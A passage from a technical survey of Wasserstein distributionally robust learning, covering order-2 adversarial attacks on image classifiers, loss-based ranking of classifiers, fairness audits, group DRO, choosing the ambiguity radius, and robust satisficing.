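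|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 58.7% | 46.4% (197) | 42.6% (73) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Wang and colleagues) | 92.4% | 52.3% | 39.3% (28) | 34.7% (14) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 46.7% | 31.4% (5) | 25.2% (4) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.5% | 14.5% | 8.1% (4) | 4.1% (4) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.9% | 15.3% | 8.3% (44) | 2.7% (10) |

So the 2023 attack overstated robust accuracy by at least 10 to 22 points on these five networks. Anyone who used that attack to compare a network's order-2 accuracy with its pointwise accuracy would have underestimated the difference.

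The new figures are probably still too high. Le and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the three ResNet-18 networks, which took 45 to 104 minutes. At order ∞, accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.5%, 27.7% and 25.3%, or 1.5 to 3 points lower than under the nearby-error search. So for some images AutoAttack found errors within ε that the search had missed. Pooling the candidates from both attacks could only lower the order-2 accuracy.

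The search limit of 4ε also seems to matter when the budget is large. At order 1, candidates from the Wasserstein gradient attack reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet ResNet-18 networks to 0%, while the nearby-error search left it at 2.0% and 1.3%, probably because it found no error for those images within 16 steps. The search could also overstate the attack's strength, because the published pseudocode has no step that keeps pixels within their valid range. If the code has none either, some of the nearby errors may not be valid images.

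Changing the order can change which network looks best. Le and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network by Xu and colleagues that has the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture as Wang's. It does slightly worse than Wang's at order ∞ (65.8% against 67.5% under the minimum-margin attack) but better at order 2 (40.8% against 34.7% under the nearby-error search). As in the earlier comparison of two sets of margins, the network with fewer errors inside the pointwise limit doesn't necessarily have errors that are further away overall.

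### Losses that rank classifiers wrongly

Since the robust classification error is hard to compute, it is tempting to compare classifiers by their worst-case cross-entropy. Le and colleagues prove that such a comparison can't be reliable in general. Fix the order and the ground distance, with an infinite label cost. They ask which losses rank every pair of classifiers as the robust classification error does, for every data set and every positive radius. Only losses of the form

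$$\ell(y,s)=b_y+a\cdot\mathbb 1\{s\text{ is an error for label }y\},\qquad a>0$$

pass this test, where s is the vector of scores and b_y is an offset that depends only on the label. These losses work because the adversary can't change labels. The offsets add the same constant for every classifier, and what remains is a multiple of the robust error.

No other loss works, because a loss that assigns different values to two correct predictions, as cross-entropy does, can be lower on average for a classifier that makes more errors. With two classes, suppose classifier A is right with a score of 5 on 90% of the examples and wrong with a score of −1 on the rest, while classifier B is right on every example but with a score of only 0.1. The average cross-entropy is 0.14 for A and 0.64 for B, even though A makes more errors. The proof uses similar constructions to show that all errors on a label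 must have the same loss, and that the penalty for an error must be the same for every label. It then places the examples far apart and keeps the scores constant around each one, so that an adversary with a positive radius can hardly change the comparison.

The same characterisation holds without an adversary, so this disagreement isn't specific to Wasserstein robustness. It also doesn't contradict the classical consistency results, which show that a classifier approaching the lowest possible cross-entropy over all scoring functions also approaches the lowest possible error rate. Those results concern the limit of perfect training, while Le and colleagues compare two arbitrary classifiers, as anyone choosing between trained models has to do.

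Their other theorem shows how large the disagreement can be. It applies when the least bad error has no higher loss than the worst correct prediction, and some correct prediction has a lower loss than any error. Cross-entropy with ten classes meets these conditions. For example, a network that gives the correct label 11% and each rival slightly less is right with a loss of 2.2, while one that gives the correct label 49% and a single rival 51% is wrong with a loss of 0.71. For any such loss, any order and any positive radius, there are data and two classifiers such that the first has zero robust error and the second has a robust error as close to 100% as desired, yet the second has the lower worst-case loss.

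The construction for finite orders can be checked by hand with one observation at 0, two classes, order 1 and a radius of 0.1. Classifier A is confidently right everywhere except at a single point at distance 0.101, where its scores are tied, which counts as an error. The adversary can move 99% of the probability there, so the robust error is 99%. The loss at a tie is log 2, or 0.693, so the worst-case cross-entropy is about 0.686. Classifier B is right everywhere with a score of 0.01. Its robust error is zero, but its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.688, slightly higher than A's. With ten classes, B's loss could be close to log 10, or 2.3, and worst-case cross-entropy would strongly favor A.

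No trained network has an isolated bad point like A's, so the theorem shows that worst-case cross-entropy can mislead but not how often it does. The theorem also covers the hinge and DLR losses. Bai and colleagues' rectified loss meets the condition too, because it is zero for errors and approaches zero for barely correct predictions. Rectification stops an attack from wasting its budget, but it doesn't make the loss a safe way to rank classifiers.

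Ho-Nguyen and Wright's ramp loss comes from solving the adversary's problem for the zero-one loss and is evaluated on the data before the adversary moves it, so it isn't an exception. An adversary who maximised the ramp loss itself would be solving a different problem.

To look for reversals in practice, Le and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other trained networks. They computed the worst case for each loss separately, over the same candidate points. On the full test set, one of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at orders 1, 2 and ∞. This is good evidence that the problem can affect a real choice between models, but one network isn't enough to show that it is common.

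For each of the eight pairs of networks, Le and colleagues also chose one unaltered test image, treated it as the entire data set, and found that the loss ranked the two networks in the wrong order. One network misclassified the image, so its error was 100%. The other classified the image and all its candidate points correctly, so its error was 0%, but it had the higher cross-entropy. Because they selected the images for this property, these results only confirm that ordinary networks can behave as the theorem describes.

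Le and colleagues recommend using a surrogate loss to guide the search for errors, because that step needs a gradient, then switching to the zero-one loss for the allocation, where the linear program can handle it exactly.

### Training against the shared budget

In their 2025 follow-up, Bai and colleagues train networks against the order-2 adversary. They extend TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for changes in the network's predictions under attack. They use the rectified loss to choose the attack and cross-entropy to update the network. The rectified loss is unsuitable for updates because it is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient for correcting them.

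Training proceeds in batches of 512 images, while the adversary's budget covers the whole training set. To give each batch a fair share, Bai and colleagues set its radius to

$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}$$

where Υ_B and Υ are the root mean square gradient lengths over the batch and over the training set. Batches on which the loss is steeper get more. With two batches whose gradient lengths are 3 and 1, Υ is 2.24 and the batches get radii of 1.34ε and 0.45ε, whose mean square is ε². If the network stood still, the batch attacks would together stay within the overall budget. In reality Υ changes with every update, so they re-estimate it from a random 10% of the training images before each batch. The batch attack is weaker than the full order-2 attack, leaving up to 7 points more accuracy, but much stronger than a pointwise one.

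Training from scratch would take a lot of computation, so they fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted pointwise attacks, using 20 passes through the original training images. The networks are the original TRADES network, one by Chen and Lee, and three that Gowal, Cui and Wang and their colleagues had trained with extra data. The table gives each network's best result among the configurations tried, at a radius of 8/255, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

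| Network | Unaltered images | Pointwise attack | Order-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.7% (−1.2) | 60.0% (+2.9) | 50.5% (+7.5) |
| Chen and Lee | 85.4% (−1.1) | 62.1% (+2.0) | 53.4% (+9.7) |
| Gowal | 85.9% (−3.6) | 63.4% (−3.1) | 52.1% (+1.2) |
| Cui | 88.9% (−3.3) | 68.7% (−2.2) | 58.0% (+4.9) |
| Wang | 91.5% (−1.0) | 69.2% (−1.4) | 55.9% (+3.8) |

Every network gained accuracy against the order-2 attack and lost some on unaltered images. The two trained only on the original data also became more robust to pointwise attacks, while the other three became less robust. Bai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the small original data set may have undone some of the benefit of the extra data. The learning rate also affected the results. At ten times the rate used in its best whole-network run, Cui's network fell to 57.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 18.7% under the order-2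 attack.

Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how often such shifts occur. Suppose a network is given either unaltered images or images with a shift as harmful as this attack. Fine-tuning Chen and Lee's network then helps on average if the shift accounts for more than about 10% of use, because the gain under the shift is nearly nine times the loss on unaltered images. For Gowal's network, the shift would have to account for more than about 76%.

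These break-even points are correct only if the measured gains are accurate, and Bai and colleagues measured those gains with the same kind of gradient attack that they had trained against. On Wang's network before fine-tuning, accuracy was 52% under that attack and 35% under the nearby-error search. Fine-tuning may have moved errors further from the images, or it may have made them harder for this attack to find. Running the two-stage attack on the fine-tuned networks could show which happened, but Le and colleagues tested only networks from RobustBench, not the fine-tuned ones.

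## Minority groups and changes in group size

An average over a small group depends on few examples, so the adversary needs little budget to change it. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data, and the adversary takes correctly classified members amounting to 1% of all the data and moves them a distance of 0.1, so that they become misclassified. At order 1, this requires a budget of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The overall error rate rises by one percentage point, but the group's own error rate rises by 20, because the moved examples are a fifth of the group.

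An adversary targets a small group when it maximises a quantity averaged within groups, as common fairness measures are. If it maximises overall error instead, it gains nothing extra by targeting that group, because moving 1% of the probability adds one percentage point of error whichever group it comes from.

### The worst case for a fairness audit

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, derive the worst case for measures that compare how often a classifier favours members of each of two groups. Demographic parity compares the groups as a whole, while equalized odds compares members of the two groups who have the same true label. The paper treats the recorded labels and group memberships as correct, so it assigns an infinite transport cost to changing either.

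Suppose a lender approves a larger share of group A than of group B, and the adversary wants to widen the gap. Moving a rejected member of A across the decision boundary helps, and so does moving an approved member of B. This is the knapsack problem again, except that the items now differ in value. With N people, a switch in a group whose share of the data is s widens the gap by 1/(Ns) and costs d^p/N, where d is the person's distance from the boundary. The adversary makes the switches with the most value per unit of cost, which are those with

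$$d\;\le\;\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda^* s}\Big)^{1/p}$$

In the worst-case distribution, each of these people is at the nearest point across the boundary, and everyone else stays where they are. The adversary may move only part of the probability mass exactly at the cut-off. If B is 5% of the data and A is 95%, the cut-off for B is 19 times as far from the boundary as the cut-off for A at order 1, and 4.4 times as far at order 2.

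Suppose 1% of each group can be switched within a distance of 0.01, 2% within 0.02, and so on. With a Wasserstein distance of order 1 and a radius of 0.001, the adversary uses 95% of its budget on group B and widens the gap by 20.5 percentage points, 19.5 of them from that group. If the groups were the same size, the gap would widen by only 8.9 points.

Ehyaei and colleagues conclude that fairness is much harder to certify when the minority is small. They base this on a simplified bound for order ∞, which divides the probability near the boundary by the smaller group's share. But their exact formula for order ∞ doesn't contain the groups' sizes. It adds the fraction of group A that the adversary can switch within the radius to the corresponding fraction of group B. The small group's extra exposure therefore comes from the shared budget and disappears when each person has a separate limit.

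To show how unstable ordinary fairness measurements are, they used eight data sets: two on income, two on health care, and one each on bank marketing, home-equity credit (HELOC), law-school admissions and celebrity photographs. In one test, they drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier and measured its fairness, repeating this 10,000 times. In the other, they trained one classifier and redrew only the records used to measure its fairness. The measured gaps varied widely in both tests, notably on HELOC.

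The HELOC groups are people above and below the median age, so small group size can't explain the variation there. Some variation is sampling error. With approval rates near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of 3.2 points if each group has 500 people, and 7.3 points if one group has 50 and the other 950.

Another experiment on HELOC compared the gap in the sample, the gap in the full data set, and the worst-case gap at order 2 and a radius of 0.01 for 10,000 classifiers, each trained on 1,000 records. The worst-case gap was usually above the gap in the full data set, as the theory predicts. This is evidence that the audit can protect against an unlucky sample. The result is weak evidence about pessimism under a real shift, because the samples came from the full data set, and because a large enough radius would make almost any upper bound hold.

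### What the same ball leaves out

Suppose a model misclassifies 50% of the small group and 5% of everyone else. When the group is 5% of the population, the overall error is 7.25%. If the group grows to 50%, the error rises to 27.5%, even though nothing about any individual has changed.

A Wasserstein adversary can produce this shift only by turning majority examples into minority ones. If the two groups are a distance of 10 apart, moving 45% of the probability gives an order-1 Wasserstein distance of 4.5, which is 4,500 times that of the small edits that raised the group's error by 20 points. A ball with a radius of 0.001 therefore protects against those edits but hardly at all against growth of the group.

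Enlarging the radius doesn't solve the problem. At a radius of 4.5, the adversary could instead move every example by up to 4.5. If that is enough to make the model misclassify every example, the worst-case error is 100%, and the modeller learns nothing about what happens when the group grows.

If the transport cost of changing group membership is infinite, no radius is large enough to include a change in group size. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that every distribution in their ball has the same share of each combination of group and label as the data. This doesn't matter for equalized odds, which compares rates within those combinations, but it does matter for demographic parity. Suppose a lender approves 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in a group. If the qualified share falls from a half to a quarter, the group's approval rate falls from 50% to 35%, but the ball doesn't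 contain this shift.

Reweighting handles growth more naturally, but it can be far too pessimistic. To grow the group from 5% to 50%, the adversary must be able to multiply an example's probability by ten. An adversary who can do that to any example will choose the misclassified ones, whichever group they belong to, and raise the error from 7.25% to 72.5%.

### Subpopulations defined by their inputs

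Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, attribute this pessimism to letting the adversary select examples by input and label together. Their adversary may choose any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α₀ of the data, but only according to the inputs, so the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. The modeller doesn't need to know the groups, which matters to American lenders, for example, because the law generally bars them from asking applicants about race.

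The worst-case loss is then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_0}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid x]\big)$$

This is the CVaR of the expected loss at each input, whereas the joint adversary's worst case is the CVaR of the individual losses. In the example, if the inputs reveal who is in the group, and every member has a 50% chance of an error while everyone else has a 5% chance, the input-based adversary does best by growing the group to 50% of the population when α₀ = 0.1. The worst-case error is then 27.5%, compared with 72.5% for the joint adversary. The difference disappears if the inputs determine the labels, because the input-based adversary can then find the errors from the inputs alone.

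Duchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regression in which 85% of the examples have positive inputs and 15% have negative inputs. The outcome is the absolute value of the input, with noise added only when the input is positive, and the model is a line through the origin. Ordinary training fits the majority with a slope of 1, and its average absolute error is 0.8 on the majority and 1 on the minority. At α₀ = 0.15, the joint adversary's worst case has a loss of 1.9, and about three quarters of its examples come from the noisy majority. The input-based adversary's worst case has a loss of 1.2, and most of its examples come from the minority. A slope of 0.5 would lower the minority's error to 0.75 and raise the majority's only to 0.83, but an adversary that concentrates on noisy examples gives the modeller less reason to choose that slope. Mislabelled examples affect the joint adversary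 in the same way.

Most data sets contain each input only once, so the expected loss at each input is unknown. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the input and require the adversary to give similar weights to nearby inputs. In the dual problem, this requirement becomes a transport plan that shifts loss from one example to another, with a penalty that grows with distance. The plan mostly averages away a single high loss among low ones but preserves a cluster of high losses. The method reduces to ordinary training if the adversary must weight all inputs equally, and to the joint method if there is no smoothness requirement.

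The statistical guarantee is weak when there are many input variables. With 50 input variables and n examples, the guaranteed error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/51), so halving it could take 2^51 times as much data. In simulations with 50 input variables and more than 1,000 examples, however, the method had a lower loss on the hardest 5% of the population than either ordinary or joint training.

The results on real data are from 2020 and use simple models. In predicting how similar people judge two words to be, ordinary training was close to random guessing on about the hardest 5% of word pairs. Joint training cut the error on those pairs by nearly half, and the input-based method cut it further. The input-based method also had the lowest loss when Duchi and colleagues trained on 1,500 red wines and predicted the quality of white ones, although that shift isn't a change in subpopulations.

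The clearest sign of harm from pessimism came from COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether convicted people will reoffend. For each of seven attributes, such as race, sex and age, Duchi and colleagues split the test data into two groups and recorded the error on the worse group, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test data. Ordinary training gave errors of 37.5% to 44.6%. One version of joint training raised these errors by 1 to 7 percentage points, and another raised them by 4 to 11. The better of two input-based settings lowered the error by 1.1 to 2.6 points for six attributes and raised it by 0.4 points for the seventh, being young.

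Joint training made the model worse for the groups it might have been expected to protect. The joint adversary reweights examples instead of moving them, so the result is evidence against that kind of ambiguity set, but not directly against Wasserstein balls. Reoffending is hard to predict from these inputs, and many of the highest losses were probably noise.

The assumption that labels follow the same distribution given the inputs can also be too optimistic. For example, income might affect reoffending and differ between groups but be missing from the data. Duchi and colleagues therefore let the modeller bound how much such hidden factors can change the expected loss. Raising the bound brings the method closer to the joint one and makes it more pessimistic.

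### Free group shares and a ball inside each group

When the groups are known, the modeller can treat changes in their size separately from changes within them. Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) in 2020, in which the adversary can choose any group shares but each group's distribution stays as it is in the data. The worst case puts all the probability on the group with the highest average loss. In the earlier example, this gives an error of 50%, however far apart the groups are.

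This protects against growth of the group, but it relies on the few minority examples being representative. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, add a Wasserstein ball inside each group:

$$\Big\{\sum_g \beta_g Q_g:\;\; \beta_g\ge 0,\;\; \sum_g\beta_g=1,\;\; W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

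Here P_g is the distribution of group g in the data, β_g is its new share and n_g is its number of training examples. The ball is wider for small groups because their data are less reliable. The Wasserstein order is ∞, so the limit on movement applies to each example separately.

Jo and colleagues measure the distance between two images as the distance between their representations just before the network's last layer. At each training step, the algorithm picks a random group and an example from it, then shifts the example's representation in the direction that raises the loss, up to the group's radius. It increases the group's weight according to the resulting loss and updates the network using that weight. The shifted representation may be one that no real image would produce, which would make the method more pessimistic than the ambiguity set requires. Jo and colleagues expect this effect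 to be negligible but don't prove it.

Related work divides the uncertainty in other ways. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) uses an order-1 ball inside each group, which lets the adversary concentrate on a few of that group's members. *TPO* (2026), on training language models on people's preferences between responses, limits changes in group shares as well as changes within groups. It sets the distance between any two groups to 1, so a group's growth from 5% to 50% counts as a distance of 0.45 however different the groups' examples are. Separate radii limit the changes to prompts and to preferences within each group.

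A transport distance can reproduce Group DRO if it ignores where the examples are. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) proves this for groups of equal size, using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one distribution with those within another. The modeller, who must still know the groups, sets the distances between examples so that the groups themselves are the only candidate distributions at radius zero.

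Jo and colleagues tested their method on image sets in which a misleading feature usually goes with the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against a water background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one against land. In CelebA, celebrity photographs used here to predict blond hair, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. These group sizes make the smallest group's radius about eight times the largest group's in Waterbirds and seven times in CelebA.

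They then changed the minority group between training and testing. The waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in testing. The blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing. In a third dataset, of coloured digits, they rotated the minority group's test images by 90 degrees. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs. LISA, DFR and PDE are other methods that use group labels to blend images or balance the training data.

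| Method | Digits, shifted | Waterbirds, shifted | CelebA, shifted | CelebA, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 65.9% | 91.7% | 59.8% | 89.3% |
| LISA | 42.9% | 79.1% | 60.6% | 89.3% |
| DFR | 28.0% | 89.2% | 50.3% | 80.7% |
| PDE | 65.3% | 84.4% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| Hierarchical set | 71.8% | 93.7% | 72.1% | 90.4% |

On the original CelebA data, the hierarchical method's average accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 92.6% for Group DRO, so the extra caution did not visibly reduce average accuracy there. On the shifted data, its average accuracy was 1.1 points lower than Group DRO's, but its worst-group accuracy was 12.3 points higher. That gain was only 2 points on Waterbirds. The CelebA result may depend on few images, because the original test set contains only 180 blond men and few of them wear glasses.

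The shifts suit the method because each one changes only the minority group. But Jo and colleagues chose ε without using the shifted test images. They ordered each group's training images by similarity, held out the 20% at one end and then the 20% at the other, and chose the ε that gave the best minority accuracy on the held-out images. In Waterbirds, this ordering separated long-beaked from short-beaked birds.

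Jo and colleagues also trained networks with a standard Wasserstein ball around the whole data set, using the same distance between representations. Across a wide range of radii, these networks' worst-group accuracy on the two shifted photograph sets stayed well below the hierarchical method's 93.7% and 72.1%. Jo and colleagues attribute the gap to the standard ball's fixed group shares and its single radius for all groups. The hierarchical method changes both at once, but Group DRO helps to separate their effects because it lets the group shares vary and uses no ball. On Waterbirds, Group DRO came within 2 points of the hierarchical method, so letting the shares vary appears to account for most of the advantage over the standard ball. On CelebA, it fell 12 points short, and the ball inside each group mattered much more there.

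## How large the ambiguity set should be

The classical way to choose the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, so that the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss. Much of the charge of over-pessimism starts here, because such a ball can be enormous. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved a guarantee of this kind. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, summarise the radius it needs as being of order

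$$n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$$

where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. The table ignores constants.

| Dimensions | Radius with 10,000 examples | Extra data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 4 times as much |
| 5 | 0.16 | 32 times as much |
| 20 | 0.63 | about a million times as much |

For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives 0.997. The attacks on image classifiers used a radius of 8/255, about 0.03, so those results do not guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution.

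A better proof would not remove the problem. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate. The points within 0.27 of an example form a small cube with sides of 0.54 and a volume of 0.54²⁰, or about 4.4 millionths. With ten thousand examples, the small cubes cover less than 5% of the large one. The other 95% of the true distribution lies more than 0.27 from every example, so its order-1 distance from the data is more than 0.25, whatever the sample. No two points in the cube are more than 1 apart, so an adversary with a radius of 0.25 can move a quarter of the examples anywhere in the cube. Real data are rarely spread this evenly, which helps, but it's hard to know in advance by how much.

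### What the ball has to contain

A modeller usually needs much less than the whole distribution. For example, when the task is to estimate the mean of the cube distribution under squared error, the best answer depends only on that mean, so the ball only needs to contain some distribution with the same mean. Shifting every example by the gap between the sample mean and the true mean produces such a distribution. With 10,000 examples, a typical coordinate of the sample mean is off by about 0.003, and the largest of the 20 errors is about 0.006. A radius of about 0.006 is therefore enough, which is some forty times smaller than 0.25, and the required radius shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any fixed dimension.

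Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, whose work Li and colleagues summarise, turned this idea into a general theory. They require the ball to contain a distribution with the same optimal parameters as the true distribution, and obtain asymptotic confidence intervals using a ball radius of order n^(−1/2). Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani prove finite-sample guarantees at this rate for structured models such as linear ones. Gao avoids the dependence on dimension by measuring the complexity of the candidate losses instead of the distance between distributions.

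Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, study how the radius affects the performance of a controller that steers an unstable system through random disturbances. They compare a controller that is robust over an order-2 Wasserstein ball with one designed with full knowledge of the true distribution. They prove that if the ball contains the true distribution, the robust controller's excess cost grows at most linearly with the radius while the radius is small, and at most quadratically after that. In their 14-dimensional example, however, guaranteeing that the ball contains the true distribution takes a prohibitive number of samples, because halving the radius requires 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many.

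In the simulations, the bound on the excess cost often held even when the true distribution was outside the ball. This is probably because the controller's cost depends on the disturbances only through their covariance matrix, which takes far fewer samples to estimate well than the whole distribution does. With 50 or 100 samples, a small radius lowered the excess cost, and a larger one raised it again. With more samples, up to 50,000, every increase in the radius made the controller worse. At large radii, the controllers all had about the same excess cost, regardless of the number of samples.

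That experiment has no distribution shift, since the future disturbances come from the same distribution as the samples. The n^(−1/2) results make the same assumption, and I think this is their main limit as a defence. Li and colleagues point out that if the radius vanishes as the sample grows, robust training can remedy overfitting but not a sizeable shift. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, collecting more images from the old one will not bring the two scanners' image distributions closer together.

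### How an absurd worst case yields an ordinary model

For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − r), where r is the score y(wᵀx + b), order-1 robust training is equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights when labels are fixed and inputs are unbounded. Moving an input by a distance t changes its score by at most t‖w‖_*, and the loss changes by no more than the score does. The average distance moved is at most ε, so the adversary can add at most ε‖w‖_* to the expected loss.

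The adversary can also get as close to this limit as desired, in the same way as with the insurer's loss: by moving a small probability m a distance of ε/m, in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For an example with score r, the shortfall is m·max(0, r − 1), which vanishes as m tends to zero. The robust problem is therefore

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

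This is a support vector machine with a norm penalty. For other losses, the first half of the argument shows that the worst case is at most the average loss plus ε times the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the loss in the input. The worst case equals this bound if the loss is convex and the inputs are unbounded.

How far the worst-case distribution moves probability does not affect the trained weights, because training uses only the size of the penalty, and much smaller moves of more examples can produce the same penalty. Suppose 30 of 100 examples have scores below 1, and the radius is 0.06. Moving each of the 30 by 0.2 adds exactly 0.06‖w‖_* to the average loss. So does moving one of them by 6, or a hundredth of one by 600. The implausibility of the last distribution is therefore no reason to reject the classifier, unless the first is implausible too.

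A large enough radius still makes the model useless. With one positive example at 1, one negative example at −1 and no offset b, the objective is max(0, 1 − w) + εw for w ≥ 0. Its minimum is at w = 1 for every radius ε below 1 and at w = 0 for every radius above 1. As the radius rises from 0 to 1, the loss estimate becomes more pessimistic, with the worst-case loss rising from 0 to 1, but the classifier stays the same. Above 1, the classifier gives every input a score of zero.

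The order-2 Wasserstein distance gives a similar result for regression with squared error. If only the inputs can move, the adversary can raise the root mean square error by up to ε‖w‖_*, so robust training minimises that error plus ε‖w‖_*. When the ground distance is the largest change in any coordinate, ‖w‖_* is the sum of the absolute weights, and the method is the square-root lasso.

The equivalence has limits. If the inputs are bounded, the penalty can overstate what the adversary can do. For a neural network, the steepest slope is hard to compute, and penalising an upper bound on it can be more cautious than using the ball itself. The zero-one loss jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant. But where the equivalence holds, a modeller can choose ε like any other penalty weight, by trying several values on held-out data. If that data comes from the same source, the modeller can use it to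 detect overfitting, but not to tell how far the population will shift.

### Error under one particular shift

Li and colleagues ask how well a model trained on one distribution, the source, performs on another, the target. They measure its excess error, which is its expected loss on the target minus the lowest loss that any candidate model could achieve there. Let D be the order-1 distance between source and target. For robust training, their bound amounts to

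$$\text{excess error}\;\le\; L\max(0,\,D-\varepsilon)\;+\;\Lambda(\varepsilon)\;+\;(J_S-J_T)\;+\;\text{sampling error}$$

L is the steepest slope of any candidate model's loss. Λ(ε) is the most that an adversary with radius ε can add to the source loss of the model with the lowest source loss. J_S and J_T are the lowest achievable losses on the source and target, which don't depend on the method. The sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2).

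As the radius ε grows, the term with L, which captures sensitivity to the shift, falls to zero once the ball reaches the target, while the regularisation penalty Λ(ε) rises. Suppose L is 1, the size of the shift D is 0.5, and Λ(ε) is 0.4ε. The two terms add up to 0.5 at radius zero, 0.35 at 0.25, 0.2 at 0.5 and 0.4 at 1. The best radius here equals the size of the shift, and doubling that radius doubles the bound.

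For ordinary training, Li and colleagues give a bound with LD in place of these two terms, which is 0.5 in the example. Comparing the two bounds exaggerates the advantage of robust training. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the model that is best for the source. By the definition of Λ, no shift of size D can add more than Λ(D), here 0.2, to that model's loss. The robust bound at its best radius gives the same figure. The theory therefore explains the trade-off in choosing a radius but does not prove that robust training does better on a given target.

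Λ is also a worst case over directions, but a real shift may point in a different direction. Suppose the loss is linear and every input moves by the same vector of length D. If the vector points in a random direction in 100 dimensions, the loss typically changes by about a tenth of the worst-case amount, and half the time it falls. The training objective includes the full penalty in either case. Li and colleagues note that real shifts are often not aligned with the worst-case direction. An attacker or a strategic applicant who responds to the model may cause a shift close to that direction, but there is no reason to expect the same of shifts caused by weather or new equipment.

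### Robust satisficing

One softer objective drops the fixed radius. Long, Sim and Zhou proposed robust satisficing in 2023. The modeller names an acceptable expected loss τ, a little above the lowest achievable training loss, and solves

$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge0}\;k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\tau+k\,W_1(Q,P_N)\quad\text{for every }Q$$

The solution is the model whose loss rises above τ most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data. This rate, k, is the model's fragility. In the bound on excess error, kD replaces the term containing L, and τ minus the lowest training loss replaces Λ(ε).

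For the linear classifier with hinge loss, the constraint can hold only if k is at least ‖w‖_*, since otherwise the adversary could gain without limit by moving probability further away. Robust satisficing therefore minimises ‖w‖_* subject to an average hinge loss of at most τ. This is the constrained version of the penalised problem that the Wasserstein ball produces. Li and colleagues cite a more general result by Wang, Ran and colleagues that, for convex objectives, the two methods return the same solution when ε and τ are chosen suitably. The methods differ in whether the modeller has to specify ε or τ.

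That can matter a good deal, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. A model chooses a number x between 0 and 1, its loss is |1 − xz|, and the only observation is z = 1. Ordinary training picks x = 1, and so does robust training at any radius below 1. Satisficing with τ = 0.6 picks x = 0.4. These are the losses if the future value of z is different:

| Future z | Ordinary, or robust with radius below 1 | Satisficing, τ = 0.6 |
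|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

Satisficing is certain to lose some accuracy on the source distribution, in exchange for a loss that rises more slowly as the data shift away from it. Unlike a Wasserstein ball, it gives no single worst-case bound, because its guarantee loosens as the shift grows.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on a newsvendor with two products. Demand for each product has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the newsvendor has room for 105 units in total. An unsold unit costs 1, and a missed sale costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. As in Byeon's newsvendor problem, an unrestricted order-1 ball would not change what the newsvendor stocks, so Li and colleagues restricted the adversary to normal distributions with shifted means.

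When the size of the shift was known but its direction was drawn at random 500 times, robust training had lower losses overall than satisficing, which did worse than ordinary training. The robust newsvendor stocks more of product 2. This raises losses if demand for product 1 rises, but lowers them by more if demand for product 2 rises, because missed sales of product 2 are expensive.

They then fixed the direction and guessed the size, with guesses from a third to four times the true value. If demand rose mainly for product 2, both robust methods improved on ordinary training when the guess was far too low, and satisficing could beat robust training. If demand rose mainly for product 1, the extra stock was of the wrong product. Robust training then performed much like ordinary training for small guesses and steadily worse for large ones, while satisficing got worse quickly.

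A second simulation shows how expensive an oversized ball can be. Ten stores order stock in advance, then move it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit once they know demand. Demand rises in a known direction by an unknown amount. When advance orders cost 5 per unit and the guess of that amount was too high, using the ball led to so much stock that total costs were well above those of ordinary training. The additional stock had no benefit because there were already almost no emergency orders. When advance orders cost 20 per unit, using the ball added less stock and could beat satisficing. Satisficing had the lower 95th percentile of costs in most settings, whatever the price of advance orders.

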